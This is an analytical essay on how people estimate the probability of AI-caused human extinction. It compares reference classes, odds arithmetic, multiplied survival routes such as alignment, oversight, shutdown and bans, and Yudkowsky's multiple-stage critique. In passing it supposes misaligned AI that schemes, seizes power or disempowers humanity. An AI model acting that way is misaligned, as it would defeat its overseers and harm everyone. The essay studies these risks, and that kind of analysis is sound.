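We also aren't ignorant in the way the principle requires. Keynes's rule applies only if we have no grounds for unequal probabilities, and we know a good deal about how governments keep treaties and how engineers find faults in new machines. This knowledge may favour the critic or the forecaster, but either way it replaces the equal shares. (Experiments suggest that people drift towards equal shares even when they know better.)

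Norton argues that complete ignorance shouldn't be expressed as a probability at all. Someone with no evidence should give the same support to "the book is red", "the book is black" and "the book is red or black", and probabilities can't do this because they have to add up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics of the principle would use a range of probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1. A person in this position can say they have seen no reason to accept 90 percent, but they can't say it is too high, because nothing they believe rules it out.

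### The case for fifty-fifty

Some people accept all this about long lists but think that the case of just two outcomes, survival and extinction, is different. On the web forum LessWrong, a commenter on a post about overconfident predictions of doom argued that we can't predict what will happen once AI transforms the world, so we shouldn't favor survival over extinction. On this view, it makes sense to put survival at 50 percent unless someone really knows something about superintelligence.

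Another commenter replied with a parody. If we have no idea what will happen, we also have no reason to favor any particular number of survivors, so we should spread the probability evenly from zero up to the largest number of people who might be alive. Even if that number were only today's population of about 8 billion, the chance of exactly zero survivors would be about one in 8 billion. We could instead give each person an independent 50 percent chance of surviving. About half of humanity would then survive, and the chance that everybody dies would again be practically zero. The commenter didn't believe either argument, but couldn't see how they differed in structure from the argument for fifty-fifty.

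The first commenter conceded that the choice of prior matters, then pointed out that great upheavals have wiped out whole species before. This is a sensible reason to reject an even spread over the number of survivors. Deaths in a catastrophe tend to have the same cause, so extinction is far more likely than it would be if each person's survival were a separate coin toss. But the 50 percent figure then relies on evidence about catastrophes, so it is no longer what someone would believe in total ignorance. If that evidence counts, so do facts about treaties, engineering and the behaviour of AI systems, which could move the probability away from 50 percent.

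The second commenter also pointed out that if ignorance fixes the chance of survival at 50 percent, no alignment work could raise it and nobody could lower it by deliberately building a dangerous AI.

### Has any technology ended humanity?

A better source for a prior is a record of similar cases. In 1662 John Graunt used London's parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before age six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this figure with P(doom), because anyone with the same records could check Graunt's calculations. Such a frequency is called a base rate, and the group of cases it comes from is called a reference class.

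For AI, the obvious base rate is zero. Alexander puts the argument in the mouth of an imaginary opponent: people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone. A prior of exactly zero would be too strong, since no amount of evidence could ever move it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases. After N successes in a row, the probability of another is

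(N + 1)/(N + 2)

With a hundred inventions survived, the chance of surviving the next is 101/102, which leaves about 1 percent for extinction.

The record of inventions is long and includes many that frightened people at the time. It also reflects the fact that people notice when a machine is dangerous and usually do something about it. But nobody could have looked back on a record that included human extinction, so the record is reassuring partly because only survivors can read it. Still, if major inventions often came near to killing everyone, we would expect at least a few to have killed a large part of humanity, and none has. The more serious objection is that none of the hundred inventions was more intelligent than its makers or could make plans of its own.

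Alexander therefore suggests using a different record. About a dozen times, he says, a species such as *Australopithecus* or *Homo habilis* has given rise to a more intelligent successor, and each time the successor wiped it out. Applied to this record, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 13/14, or 93 percent, that the same will happen to us, compared with 1 percent from the earlier record.

The comparison with earlier species accounts for the pessimists' worry about greater intelligence. Being cleverer has let humans take over other animals' habitats, often without any wish to harm them. But the dozen cases are much weaker evidence than they sound. A species can disappear by gradually changing into its descendant, without being killed off, and Neanderthals left some of their DNA in many people alive today. These changes also took many thousands of years, and *Homo habilis* did not design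 its successor, test it, or decide whether to release it. Alexander doesn't rely on the 93 percent. He calls this contest "reference class tennis", a term from LessWrong, and says that the only way to win is not to play. His own estimate for extinction is 33 percent.

### First attempts and failed prophecies

Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, makes a more modest comparison with engineering, where accidents are rare in some tasks, such as modern aviation, and failure is the norm in others. New programs usually fail on their first run, and so do many prototypes and test rockets. Computer security is also hard because competent opponents look for whatever the designers missed. Langosco thinks a superintelligence would pose both difficulties, because it would be new and might work against its makers.

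If he is right about that, a high prior for failure seems reasonable. But engineers can build another rocket after a failed launch, so the base rate for first attempts going wrong is not a base rate for anything like extinction. To get from failure to extinction, a forecaster has to argue that humanity could not recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligence. A commenter under his post asked whether developers might get successive chances to align their systems, especially if these develop from language models that reason in plain English. If weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, superintelligence is less of a first attempt than it seems.

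Sceptics often look at the forecasters instead. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose forecasts of disaster from overpopulation failed. It also argues that people who predict a catastrophe should name a date after which they would admit they were wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, adds Malthus's warnings about population, the Y2K bug, and an old prediction by Yudkowsky that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". If confident predictions of doom have nearly always failed, a new one deserves a low prior even if it sounds convincing, since the earlier ones often did too.

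The blog essay *On AI Doom* checks this record case by case and finds it thinner than people suppose:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and mostly stopped worrying once they had done the calculation. The later fear of nuclear war was well founded, and a great deal of diplomacy went into preventing one.
- **Recombinant DNA.** Biologists paused their own experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules a year later. Hardly anyone had feared extinction.
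- **Y2K.** The public panic was overblown, but repairs cost an estimated $300 to $600 billion, and many systems would otherwise have failed.
- **The Large Hadron Collider.** Members of the public feared that it would create a black hole. Experts were never seriously worried.
- **Climate change.** Some people expect it to drive humanity extinct, but the experts do not agree with them.

Only the fear of nuclear weapons resembles the fear of AI in how long it has lasted and how many experts have shared it, and one case can't give us much of a base rate. In several other cases, people acted on the warning, so those cases are no evidence that ignoring it would have been safe. Sceptics could reply that these cases still support their view, because if people usually respond to serious warnings in time, they may do the same with AI.

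Shariatmadari argues against judging the forecast by its author, because a serial doom-monger can still be right. Yudkowsky's failed prediction of when nanotechnology would arrive is a good reason to trust his confidence less, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be harmless.

### Choosing between the comparisons

To find the probability of a single future event, we must first put it in a suitable reference class, but the event belongs to many classes, and they give different probabilities. Hans Reichenbach described this general problem in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. It leads some philosophers to ask whether an event has one true probability, while a forecaster has the practical problem of deciding which class to use.

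One compromise is to mix the two comparisons. Suppose AI is either like earlier inventions, with a 1 percent chance of extinction, or like a successor species, with a 93 percent chance. If both comparisons seem equally good, the mixed estimate is 47 percent. The estimate rises above 90 percent only if someone is about 97 percent sure that a successor species is the right comparison, and it falls below 10 percent only if they are about 90 percent sure that earlier inventions are. The mixture is crude, since AI may be like neither, but it shows that the disagreement is about which comparison to trust. People who trust one far more than the other do so because of what they already think a superintelligence would be like.

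### From 10 percent to 90

Sceptics sometimes argue from uncertainty alone, without using reference classes. They say the future is hard to predict, so nobody should put the probability of AI-caused extinction above 80 percent, or above 10. Langosco, who doesn't put his own estimate above 90 percent, has heard this objection both from someone who believed 10 percent and was arguing against 90, and from someone who believed half a percent and was arguing against 10. As Langosco points out in his post, uncertainty gives no reason to cap an estimate at 80 percent rather than at 1 percent or 0.1.

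He adds that 90 percent isn't much harder to reach than 10 for someone who starts close to zero. The easiest way to check this is with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Evidence changes them by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength is how many times likelier the evidence would be if AI were going to cause extinction than if it were not. A probability of 0.1 percent is odds of 1 to 999, 10 percent is 1 to 9, and 90 percent is 9 to 1. So

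from 0.1 to 10 percent: (1/9) ÷ (1/999) = 111

from 10 to 90 percent: 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81

Raising a probability from 0.1 to 10 percent takes evidence of strength 111 to 1, while raising it from 10 to 90 percent takes only 81 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy, so that a positive result is evidence of strength 90 to 1. One positive result raises the probability that a patient has the disease from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 89 percent. A doctor who accepted the first result but refused to go above 80 percent after the second would be wrong. Going from 80 to 90 percent takes evidence of strength only 2.25 to 1.

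But the second test helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors, and the same is true of arguments about AI. Ten arguments for doom that all assume a superintelligence will pursue some fixed goal provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. We also know how often the medical test is wrong, but nobody knows how often arguments about superintelligence are wrong. One of Langosco's critics wrote that having thought a question through many times is very weak evidence in a field where one has no record of successful predictions.

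Many people also reach 10 percent without needing evidence of strength 111 to 1. They may have adopted the median answer from the latest survey of AI researchers. They still need all the evidence it takes to move from 10 to 90 percent, even if someone else found it harder to reach 10 percent.

The same critic's main complaint was about the choice of comparison. If past accidents were a good reference class for an existential catastrophe, a very high risk would obviously follow, but whether they are is exactly what the two sides dispute. Langosco accepted that his post alone shouldn't persuade a sceptic that the risk is high. His point about ceilings survives this complaint, because it doesn't depend on any particular starting point. The starting point does decide how much evidence the forecaster owes us:

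| Starting point | Prior for extinction | Evidence needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A sceptical first reaction | 0.1% | 8,991 to 1 |
| A hundred harmless inventions | 1% | 909 to 1 |
| One deadly case beside five survival cases | 17% | 45 to 1 |
| Fifty-fifty | 50% | 9 to 1 |
| A dozen successor species | 93% | none |

Someone who starts from the record of inventions can fairly ask a forecaster who puts the risk at 90 percent for evidence about 900 times likelier in a world heading for extinction than in one that isn't. A plausible story alone isn't enough. A sceptic who thinks ignorance means 50 percent, but believes the risk is 1 percent, also needs strong evidence, 99 to 1 in favour of survival. No prior in the table makes 90 percent impossible, and even someone who starts from the critics' own list of six cases could reach it with evidence of 45 to 1 in favour of extinction.

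## What do critics get when they put numbers on each way of surviving?

Critics who don't want to rely on equal shares can estimate the chance that each survival route fails and multiply those chances together. Two bloggers did roughly this and got a P(doom) just below 3 percent. Three philosophers used the same formula and got results between 0.01 and 66 percent, depending on the probabilities they started with.

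### Five things that could prevent it

In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Bentham's Bulldog estimates the probability that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He lists five things that could prevent the disaster and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, talked the list over with him and wrote a paraphrase that he accepted as accurate. In shortened form it runs:

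1. People never build AI that could decide to seize power (10 percent).
2. They build it, and ordinary training makes nearly all such systems safe (70 percent).
3. Ordinary training isn't enough, but researchers invent better methods and developers use them (70 percent).
4. No method of alignment is enough, but people catch an AI doing something alarming, shut such systems down and ban them worldwide until alignment is possible (60 percent).
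5. Nobody stops the AI, but it turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

Ordinary training here means mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and the training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more common. The chance that all five routes fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percent. The table follows 1,000 futures through the list.

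| Route | Chance of working if the earlier ones fail | Futures it saves | Futures still in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Ordinary training is enough | 70% | 630 | 270 |
| Better methods are enough | 70% | 189 | 81 |
| People shut it down in time | 60% | 49 | 32 |
| AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 6 | 26 |

Each future counts only once, under the first route that works, so the five routes and doom together cover every future without overlap. The order affects how much each route seems to contribute. A shutdown saves only 49 futures because alignment has already saved most of the dangerous ones. If nobody could align AI, the same 60 percent chance would save 540 futures.

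The low total depends mostly on alignment. Someone who accepted the other three figures but thought alignment was hopeless would get 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29 percent. Adjusting the last two figures makes little difference. When Bentham's Bulldog discusses a shutdown in detail, he puts its chances at about 50 percent instead of 60, which would raise the total to 3.2 percent. He also once gave AI a 30 percent chance of being unable to defeat humanity, but cut this to 20 after learning that an advanced AI could probably run on a personal computer, raising his total from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

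### One figure is enough to rule out 90 percent

Bentham's Bulldog needs all five figures to get 2.6 percent, but only one of them to reject an estimate above 90 percent, because the chance of doom is the product of the five chances of failure and can't be larger than any of them. If people have a 60 percent chance of shutting down a misaligned AI in time, doom is at most 40 percent likely, even if every other route to survival fails. A 20 percent chance that AI can't defeat humanity limits doom to 80 percent, and a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds it limits doom to 90 percent. Bentham's Bulldog makes this point about the shutdown, saying that a 50 percent chance of it would be enough on its own to rule out near certainty of doom.

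A defender of the high estimate therefore has to reject all five figures, not just the one for ordinary training.

His other argument is for readers who find his numbers too optimistic. If each of the five routes has a 90 percent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^5, which is the 59 percent mentioned at the start. If each has an 80 percent chance of failing, the result is 33 percent. At 50 percent, which he suggests for someone who has no idea about any of the routes, it is 3.1 percent. For the result to exceed 90 percent, each route needs about a 98 percent chance of failing, as calculated earlier.

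This persuades many people because 90 percent already sounds pessimistic for a single stage. But 98 percent could be reasonable if the evidence against each route were strong enough, as it is for the amateur's ways of beating the chess engine.

### How much each figure has to cover

The paraphrase shows that a single route can require several things to go right. For a shutdown to save humanity, people must notice the danger, governments must agree to a worldwide ban, and the ban must last until researchers have solved alignment. If each step is equally likely once the earlier ones have happened, each needs a chance of about 84 percent for the whole route to have a 60 percent chance. The route through better methods has two steps, inventing the methods and getting developers to use them. On the same assumption, each of these also needs about 84 percent for the route to have a 70 percent chance.

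A route's chance should also reflect the failures before it. Bentham's Bulldog says that his figures do this, but he gives better methods the same 70 percent that he gives ordinary training. If ordinary training has failed, alignment has turned out to be harder than he expected, which is bad news for the better methods too. Suppose we halve their chance to 35 percent, and also halve the chance of a shutdown to 30 percent. The total becomes

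0.9 × 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.098

or almost 10 percent, nearly four times his answer. So his 2.6 percent isn't very stable, but corrections of this size don't bring it anywhere near 90 percent. (Whether people can estimate such conditional chances at all is a harder question, and Harms thinks this list is a typical case of getting them wrong.)

The figure of 2.6 percent also leaves out disasters in which AI does what somebody wants. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 8 percent to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through deliberate misuse. His probability for an AI-caused catastrophe of either kind is therefore between 8 and 10.6 percent, depending on how much the two overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against simply multiplying the chances of avoiding each disaster, but doing so would hardly matter here, since treating the two as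 independent gives 10.4 percent. The 2.6 percent figure is about a quarter of that total, so it should not be quoted as his estimate of AI-caused doom.

### From 31 percent to 2.76

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, reached nearly the same total by a different method. He had debated Liron Shapira, who runs the newsletter Doom Debates and thinks there is roughly an even chance that AI will kill everyone within our lifetimes. Shapira had listed eleven claims and argued that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins gave most of the claims a probability, including 15 percent for AGI not arriving by 2040, 30 percent for intelligence bringing moral goodness, 20 percent for people managing to stop a misaligned AGI, and 1 percent for an unaligned superintelligence sparing us.

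He also gave a 20 percent chance that things would go badly even if researchers aligned a superintelligence, because its owners might misuse it or rival superintelligences might fight.

A flowchart combining these numbers gave him a P(doom) of 30.63 percent. He then made three adjustments for evidence of a more general kind. Past predictions of doom have failed, so he multiplied by 0.75. Skilled forecasters in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an average of 0.12 percent, so he multiplied by 0.2. AI developers and governments don't behave as if they expected to die, so he multiplied by 0.6. The result was

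0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.0276

He mistakenly multiplied the probability instead of the odds. A probability of 30.63 percent is odds of about 0.44 to 1, and multiplying those odds by all three factors gives about 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8 percent.

The mistake hardly changes Robins's own answer, but it would make the method useless against a high estimate. The three factors multiply to 0.09, so his procedure can't give anyone a result above 9 percent, even someone who starts out certain of doom. A commenter named Jason noticed this limit and concluded that the three factors largely determine the outcome. Someone who starts at 90 percent and accepts the same three factors should end at 45 percent, but Robins's procedure gives 8 percent.

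The three factors also aren't independent. Skilled forecasters know about failed prophecies, which is probably one reason their estimates are so low, so Robins may be counting the prophecies twice. Commenters also doubted the 0.12 percent. The study took place in the spring of 2023, and one reader pointed out that it had deliberately sought out forecasters sceptical about AI. Another reader quoted the head of Alphabet, Sundar Pichai, as calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high", which doesn't fit well with the claim that developers aren't worried.

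Robins says some of his numbers come from "vibes" and that his final answer is in the middle of the range he already believed, 1 to 5 percent. His judgements about the routes gave him 31 percent. He got below 3 percent by deferring to other people, so his total adds little to the case that the individual routes are promising.

### Four survival stories

In their paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways of surviving, which they call survival stories: technical plateau (scientific barriers), cultural plateau (a ban), alignment, and oversight (detecting and disabling dangerous AI).

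The philosophers compare the calculation to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first heads saves humanity and only four tails doom it. They don't commit themselves to a bias for each coin. They invent several characters with different opinions and work out what each one should conclude:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
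| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

As before, each story's chance assumes that the ones above it have failed. (The caption in the paper multiplies the chances of success by mistake, which would swap the results of the strong optimist and the pessimist.)

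Moderate disagreements about each story produce very large disagreements about the probability of doom. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the probability that the pessimist does. Their probabilities of doom differ by a factor of 6,561 (9⁴), while their probabilities of survival, almost 100 percent and 34 percent, differ by a factor of only about three.

The paper uses this to argue against optimists. For example, a person who gives the two plateaus together a 50 percent chance must give alignment and oversight together at least a 90 percent chance of working if the plateaus fail, or doom will not stay below 5 percent. The philosophers think each story faces serious difficulties, so they reject the strong optimist's numbers and consider the risk significant. They also want people who expect humanity to survive to explain how.

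None of their characters comes close to 90 percent, though. To reach it with four stories, someone has to give each one a chance of only about 2.6 percent. The paper gives reasons to think every story faces trouble, but they fall far short of showing that each one's chance is that low. So a method designed to worry optimists is also a problem for extreme pessimists, unless they have much stronger evidence against each story.

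### Why the philosophers get higher numbers

Bentham's Bulldog and the philosophers use the same formula, so any difference in their results must come from the inputs or from what they count as doom. To compare them, we can combine his five routes into three groups and do the same with the four stories of the alignment fan, whose outlook is closest to his.

| | Bentham's Bulldog | Alignment fan |
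|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody builds such AI | 10% | 28% |
| Chance of alignment, if somebody does | 91% | 50% |
| Chance that something else saves us, if alignment fails | 68% | 40% |
| P(doom) | 2.6% | 21.6% |

His two alignment routes both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, so he gives alignment as a whole 91 percent. The alignment fan is more confident in barriers and bans than he is, but ends up with a P(doom) more than eight times as high, mostly because of the lower alignment estimate in the second row. If the alignment fan raised that estimate from 50 to 91 percent and changed nothing else, P(doom) would fall to 3.9 percent.

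Splitting alignment into two routes therefore makes a large difference to the estimate. Someone asked for a single probability might say 70 percent. Someone asked first about ordinary training and then about better methods might say 70 percent twice, which gives a 91 percent chance that at least one works and cuts the chance of failure from 30 percent to 9. The second estimate could be more accurate if thinking about better methods brings up possibilities that the single question missed, but the difference could also come from how the question was asked.

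The length of the period also matters. *AI Survival Stories* asks whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and even tiny risks add up over that time. If a ban has a 99.9 percent chance of lasting through any given year, it has a 93 percent chance of lasting 75 years but only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000. Risk also accumulates under oversight. The philosophers argue that nearly every safety technique depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or an off switch, and that developers tend to respond to any gain in safety by building something more powerful. Periods of danger would then keep recurring, and a single one could destroy humanity.

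This explains part of the difference from Robins, who stops in 2040 and counts AGI arriving later as a way of avoiding doom. It explains less of the difference from Bentham's Bulldog, who told Harms he was thinking of the very distant future when he gave a 10 percent chance that nobody would ever build such AI.

Finally, the two estimates include different disasters. The philosophers require a technical plateau to keep AI too weak for terrorists to destroy humanity with it, so their total is meant to cover misuse, which the 2.6 percent leaves out. Adding Bentham's Bulldog's estimate for other AI-caused disasters would raise his total to around 10 percent, and the alignment fan would then be only about twice as pessimistic as he is.

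Some of the philosophers' critics dispute the inputs rather than the formula. The commentary *Defending Alignment* argues that the alignment story is plausible. In their replies to critics, the philosophers return to three of the difficulties they had raised. The first is that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours, and the two columns above differ on this claim.

### Routes missing from the list

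Dung objects that an incomplete list of survival routes makes the probability of doom too high. If Bentham's Bulldog has overlooked a route, his estimate of doom should be even lower, which strengthens his case against 90 percent. But a pessimist who goes through the same list and gets 95 percent has shown only that doom is at most 95 percent likely. The true figure could be 60 percent because of a route that isn't on the list. To defend a claim of at least 90 percent, the pessimist needs good reason to think the list is complete, or a list of ways AI could destroy humanity whose probabilities add up to 90 percent by themselves.

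All this assumes that each route is sufficient for survival, which critics don't always check. If one isn't, the product is no longer an upper limit. Training an AI to be friendly may keep it from turning against us, but it may not stop a terrorist from using an obedient AI to make a plague. Harms adds that a single power-hungry AI might do enough damage even if nearly all the others were aligned.

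Comparing Dung's two lists can reveal this sort of mistake. Suppose someone took 2.6 percent as the upper limit for all AI-caused doom. The blogger's own figure implies a lower limit of 8 percent for a list of disasters that includes the other ways AI might cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. A lower limit can't exceed the upper limit, so the five routes must not cover every kind of disaster on the second list.

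Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge that their list might be incomplete. They mention strange possibilities such as rescue by God or by aliens, AIs that happen to fail every time they try to destroy us, and humans who become AIs by uploading their minds. They place most of these under alignment or oversight. They also suggest adding an option for "other survival stories", but leave the calculation to the reader. Bentham's Bulldog considered adding a number for reasons he hadn't thought of, but decided not to.

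Such a catch-all is easy to add. If it has a 10 percent chance of saving humanity after everything else has failed, it reduces every estimate by a tenth:

| P(doom) from the listed routes | After a 10% catch-all |
|---|---|
| 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 65.6% | 59.0% |
| 95% | 85.5% |

The change is trivial for Bentham's Bulldog, but a forecaster who starts at 95 percent stays above 90 only if the catch-all is below about 5.3 percent. Given Dung's doubt that anyone can estimate such a number, a critic can't settle the matter by assigning 10 percent to unknown rescues. But the forecaster can't assign them zero either, and has to explain why they deserve less than about one chance in twenty.

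The possibilities we haven't thought of also include disasters. Harms warns against assuming that we have identified every way humans could lose power, and any we have missed would raise the lower limit. If we add a catch-all to both lists, we get two numbers that nobody knows how to estimate.

One specific possibility that these lists tend to leave out is recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates a catastrophe from a permanent outcome such as extinction, and connects them with the formula

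P(catastrophe followed by a permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent outcome even though the catastrophe has happened. Someone who is completely certain that AI will cause a catastrophe must still put Q below 10 percent to be above 90 percent on doom. The formula supplies no value for Q, as the paper acknowledges. A superintelligence that wanted everyone dead would presumably finish the job, so Q might be very small in that case. After an engineered plague that no AI was trying to follow up, scattered survivors would have a much better chance.

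The philosophers also suggest lowering the probability of the survival stories to account for the chance of extinction from other causes. This correction works against the critic.

### What someone without an opinion should say

In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the same paper, Grossi (2025) criticises the use of what he calls "linear" models of risk. He argues that the paper's model differs from a standard Swiss cheese model. One difference is that the layers in a standard model are all in place from the start, as when a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all check the same prescription. The survival stories don't work this way, because oversight is only needed if AI becomes powerful.

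Grossi also argues that indifference between the possibilities makes doom more likely than it seems at first. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. The moderate optimist looks like someone with no opinion, since every story gets 50 percent, and the result is 6.25 percent. But there are five possible outcomes, the four stories and doom, and a person with no reason to prefer any of them could give each 20 percent. The four conditional chances are then 20, 25, 33 and 50 percent, and

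0.8 × 0.75 × 0.667 × 0.5 ≈ 0.2

So P(doom) is 20 percent, more than three times as high. The figures differ because one person treats both results of every coin toss as equally likely, while the other treats all the final outcomes as equally likely.

There is another way to reach 20 percent. Suppose all four stories have the same chance of success, and we have no idea what it is, so we spread our probability evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The first story then has a 50 percent chance of working. If it fails, we have learned that the shared chance is probably low, and the second story gets only 33 percent. After a second failure the third gets 25 percent, and after a third failure the fourth gets 20. The probability that all four fail is

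0.5 × 0.667 × 0.75 × 0.8 ≈ 0.2

For the five routes that Bentham's Bulldog lists, this reasoning gives about a 17 percent chance that all five fail, compared with the 3.1 percent he gets by giving each a 50 percent chance. Someone who gives 50 percent every time is therefore claiming to know that the failure of one route doesn't change the odds for the next.

As the cube factory example showed, the principle of indifference can't settle which of these answers is right. It also can't justify 90 percent with these lists, because neither version goes above 20 percent. Grossi also distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A casino faces risk, because it knows every number the roulette wheel can land on and how often each comes up. An insurer asked to cover the first voyage into an uncharted sea faces uncertainty, and calculating a price to the second decimal place wouldn't mean it knew what was out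 there.

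## Is it a fallacy to multiply the stages?

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, advises people never to estimate a probability by multiplying a list of stages, as Bentham's Bulldog and Robins did. He posted the essay on Facebook in March 2016, long before either of them wrote, and his main example is an election. He thinks that people who list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each one a probability and multiply usually get too small a number, for three reasons:

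1. They judge each stage by how things look today. They should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened, and then judge the next one.
2. They overlook other ways to reach the outcome, so they insist on stages that events could skip.
3. They prefer middling probabilities. Enough middling numbers multiplied together come close to zero, and a sceptic who wants a lower answer can always add another stage.

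A LessWrong commenter illustrated the first error with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. Someone calculating the chance of drawing a hundred blue beans might multiply one third by itself a hundred times and get practically zero. The right answer is one third, because if the first bean is blue, all the others are too.

Few people would get the jar example wrong, but Yudkowsky worries that on harder questions people know the rule and still don't follow it far enough. Someone who imagines four surprising events changes their mind much less than someone who has watched them happen.

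### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, gave Trump a 2 percent chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's essay, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: a free-for-all among the candidates, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, so

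0.5^6 ≈ 0.016

or a little under 2 percent.

By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method gave him a 50 percent chance at each of the remaining two, which implied a 25 percent chance of the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky calculates that bettors must have given Trump something like a 90 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then 80 percent at the convention. Without a market to support them, he says, those numbers would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who had learned that things people call 90 percent likely happen less than nine times in ten. But anyone using these two stages would have needed numbers like those to match the market.

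The market price shows that Silver's estimates for the last two stages were wrong, but not that his total was. He could have kept the total at 2 percent by giving the last two stages a combined probability of 74 percent and each of the first four about 41 percent. Arbital also allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, since Trump surprised many people. The mistake was to think that a candidate who had survived the first four stages would still have only a 50 percent chance at each of the next two.

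Multiplication may not have been Silver's main problem. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver later said the 2 percent came from "subjective odds", not a statistical model. He had thought there was too little history to build one, because the present nomination system dates only from 1972. In early January 2016 he put Trump at 12 or 13 percent. Iowa hadn't voted yet, so at least four stages remained, and his original method would have given at most 6 percent. His January estimate was well above that but still far too low.

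Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, blames Silver's reliance on theories from political science. Wang had forecast the same race from polls alone, and he thought the polls had pointed to Trump for a long time. If so, Silver would have rated Trump too low whether he used one stage or six. Silver said afterwards that he should have started at 10 to 12 percent. Wang doubted that anyone would have heard about this revision if Trump had lost.

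Yudkowsky didn't think the second error mattered much in this case, but Arbital gives an example of it. Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, so he never had to pass the sixth stage. Dropping that stage raises Silver's figure only from 1.6 to 3.1 percent.

### How modest numbers make an extreme answer

The third error depends on the number of stages. Suppose the right probability for some event is 90 percent, and someone divides the event into stages that must all happen. The table shows the probability each stage should get, on average, and what happens if the person is reluctant to go that high.

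| Number of stages | Needed per stage for a total of 90% | Total at 90% per stage | Total at 80% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.9% | 81% | 64% |
| 5 | 97.9% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 35% | 11% |
| 24 | 99.6% | 8% | 0.5% |

Someone who thinks it arrogant to give any stage a probability above 80 percent will call even a nearly certain outcome very unlikely if it is split into enough stages. Giving 80 percent to each of 24 stages, for example, puts the probability of all of them happening at about 0.5 percent. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people are usually too sure of themselves, so a warning against overly cautious estimates was the last thing they needed. Another replied that multiplying stages in this way leads people to extremely low probabilities, which are overconfident too.

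The 59 percent that Bentham's Bulldog gets from five stages at 90 percent is in the second row. If the only reason for stopping at 90 is that 98 sounds immodest, the low total comes from the number of stages. (Pessimists also make lists, of the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and Soares has had to answer the charge that he makes the same error in reverse.)

### What Harms finds wrong with the five routes

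Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, accuses the blogger of all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog had expected the charge and replied that every figure on his list is conditional on the earlier routes having failed. He said the case of Trump was different because a candidate who got through the first three stages would very likely get through the rest, whereas a misaligned AI seemed to him far from certain to kill everyone, even if nobody had seen it misbehave beforehand. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but he says that writing "assuming the earlier ones have failed" beside a number doesn't guarantee that the number reflects those failures.

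His best evidence comes from the two alignment routes, ordinary training and better methods, which Bentham's Bulldog puts at 70 percent each. The blogger is hopeful about better methods partly because developers can direct an AI's drives by reinforcement learning and train it in many environments. But these are largely the same techniques used in ordinary training. The second figure applies only if that training has already failed, so reinforcement learning can't count as a reason for optimism again.

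He finds the same problem with reading an AI's written reasoning to catch it scheming. Catching the AI doesn't make it safe. The discovery might frighten people into a ban, but the list already counts a ban as a separate route.

A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as shorthand for all the usual alignment methods. Harms checked with Bentham's Bulldog and conceded the point. This weakens some of Harms's other criticisms, which concern that one technique, but it makes the double counting worse. If the first 70 percent already covers all the usual methods, less is left for the second 70 percent to cover.

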